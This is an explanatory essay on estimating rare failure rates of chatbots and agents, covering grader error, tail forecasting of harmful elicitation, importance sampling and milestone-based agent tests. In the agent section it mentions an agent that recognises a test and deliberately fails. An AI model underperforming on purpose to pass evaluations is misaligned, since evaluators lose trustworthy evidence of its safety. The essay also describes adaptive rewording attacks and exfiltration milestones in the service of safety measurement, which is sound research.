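A fatal car crash is hard to overlook, but a chatbot's reply that gives a lethal dose can look just like one that gives a correct dose. Language models can produce billions of test results quickly, so the grader's accuracy usually limits what an operator can claim more than the number of results does.

Suppose one reply in a million is a failure, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. A day of reference traffic then contains about 2,570 real failures and 2.57 million false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. If checking a flag takes one minute, checking them all would take more than 5,000 people a full eight-hour shift. If only one reply in a billion were a failure, about one flag in a million would be real.

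The operator could try to subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. If the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.101% instead of 0.1%, it wrongly flags ten more replies per million, which is ten times the failure rate the operator wants to measure.

Another grader can check the flags, but this helps less if the two graders make the same mistakes, as when one copy of an agent reviews another. If each grader has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, about half of the flags that both confirm would be real. If the second instead confirms a fifth of the first grader's false alarms, only about one in 200 would be real.

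Missed failures cause the opposite problem, because they can make a bad record look clean. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(sn)

When the grader catches half of the failures, 3 billion apparently clean queries give a bound of 2 × 10^-9 instead of 10^-9. To show with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90%, the operator needs 29 known failures, and the grader must flag all of them. For a very rare failure, nobody may have 29 real examples, and invented ones may be easier to spot. If the grader cannot recognise some kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no amount of clean traffic gives a bound.

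Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made much longer tests practical, so doubts about the equipment and the procedure for judging results had become more important. Zhao likewise warns that grader errors can create false precision. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which also counts borderline replies as failures, raises the measured rate, which can make a rare category of failure measurable with a benchmark. But that rate no longer covers only the failure the operator fears.

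### Forecasting from the worst queries

A clean record also doesn't show how likely each query was to draw a harmful reply. Two queries may both get harmless replies, although one would draw a harmful reply one time in 50 and the other one time in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour.

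Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and more queries bring a greater chance of including a very bad one. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues then plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to rarer queries. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values approach one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this plot.

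The next table shows how such a forecast works for an invented chatbot.

| Share of queries | Their elicitation probability is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (10^-6) | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (10^-4) | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4 between the two measured rows. A straight line means it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably find nothing, but the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces the behaviour in about one of every 15 replies.

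Jones and colleagues checked their method by generating queries that asked Anthropic's Claude models how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

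Across the same range of settings, forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were wrong by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and true probability was less than 0.02. Such an error may not matter for one query, but it matters to an operator who multiplies the probability by billions of queries.

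Most of the experiments also measured something narrower than harmful advice. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular description of how to make chlorine gas, because it can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. A smaller experiment sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

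All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in what people ask, and they simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A day of reference traffic is nearly 29,000 times larger than 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to extend that far, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

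### Sampling rare failures more efficiently

Measuring an elicitation probability by asking the same question thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way, using a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity as it runs so that it gives harmful replies more often, then sample from this unsafe version and correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts as

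probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose a question draws a particular harmful reply from the real model one time in a million, and from the unsafe version one time in 100. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about five are harmful, and each counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The estimate is 5 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million replies to find one such case.

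In tests on five smaller models that anyone can download, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. Angell and colleagues also showed that checking a single reply per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply when the model gave 10,000 randomly drawn replies to each.

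Small changes in wording had an even larger effect. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the same model rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. The reference runs of 10,000 replies are too small to confirm a probability as low as one in 8 million. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a language model to grade replies. The harmful requests came from a fixed collection rather than from ordinary traffic.

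The same idea can apply to the choice of questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that measuring a failure rate of 10^-5 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10 million runs with ordinary sampling. They tested models on arithmetic word problems in which a program varied the numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the failures. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved particular values, such as those that made it multiply 35 by 43. Sampling the difficult values more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

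As Zhao explains, such tests can still give a fair estimate if the analyst reweights the results to match how often each case occurs in use. Word problems suit the method unusually well because a program can generate every possible question and compute the correct answer. For medical questions, the analyst would have to know how often each kind of question occurs in use and find a grader that makes few errors.

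### Clean tests of agents that can try again

To test an agent, evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones, such as obtaining a password and then copying data to an outside server. They start the agent at each milestone a few times and record whether it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves how tightly a record with no successes bounds the chance that the agent completes the whole task over many attempts.

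An agent's chance of finishing a task depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent gets 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing the next milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and the chance is 1.8%.

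The same test record can support very different claims. With ten failed attempts at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. This bound holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves notes and files between sessions is closer to keeping its progress, so a developer who assumed it started fresh each time could greatly overstate its safety.

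Unlike the straight-line forecast, this bound is mathematically guaranteed if its assumptions hold, and it covers agents that learn and change tactics between attempts. The crucial assumption is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This being true on average is not enough, because if one campaign in 100 starts from a situation in which every attempt succeeds, the agent completes the task in 1% of campaigns, however many milestones there are. An agent that recognised the test and deliberately failed would also violate the assumption. The test provides no evidence about whether the assumption holds.

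### When evidence expires

Even a correct estimate can expire when the system or its use changes.

Dosing questions make up one in 1,000 of the invented chatbot's queries. If a hospital group adopts the chatbot and the share rises to one in 100, p rises tenfold to 10^-8, even though the model hasn't changed. An operator that tracks the share of dosing questions can recalculate p. New kinds of questions are harder to account for, because the old record contains nothing about them.

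If an operator updates its 30,000 agents every week, each version runs for about 5 million agent-hours, and a week without failures gives an upper bound of only 6 × 10^-7 per agent-hour. The operator could argue that most of the evidence from older versions still applies, but the risk that an update introduces a new fault limits how low a failure rate it can claim. If an update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 agent-hours, the average failure rate just after the update is at least 10^-7 per agent-hour, even if the previous version ran for 3 billion hours without a failure. A day without failures across the whole fleet would practically rule out such a common fault, but would provide little evidence against one that causes a failure once in a billion agent-hours.

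Attackers who adapt to the model's replies can undermine the evidence, and Jones and colleagues did not simulate such attackers. A real attacker can try 25 wordings of a request, keep the one closest to success and vary it again. If one of these wordings succeeds 28% of the time, sending it ten times gives a 96% chance of at least one harmful reply.
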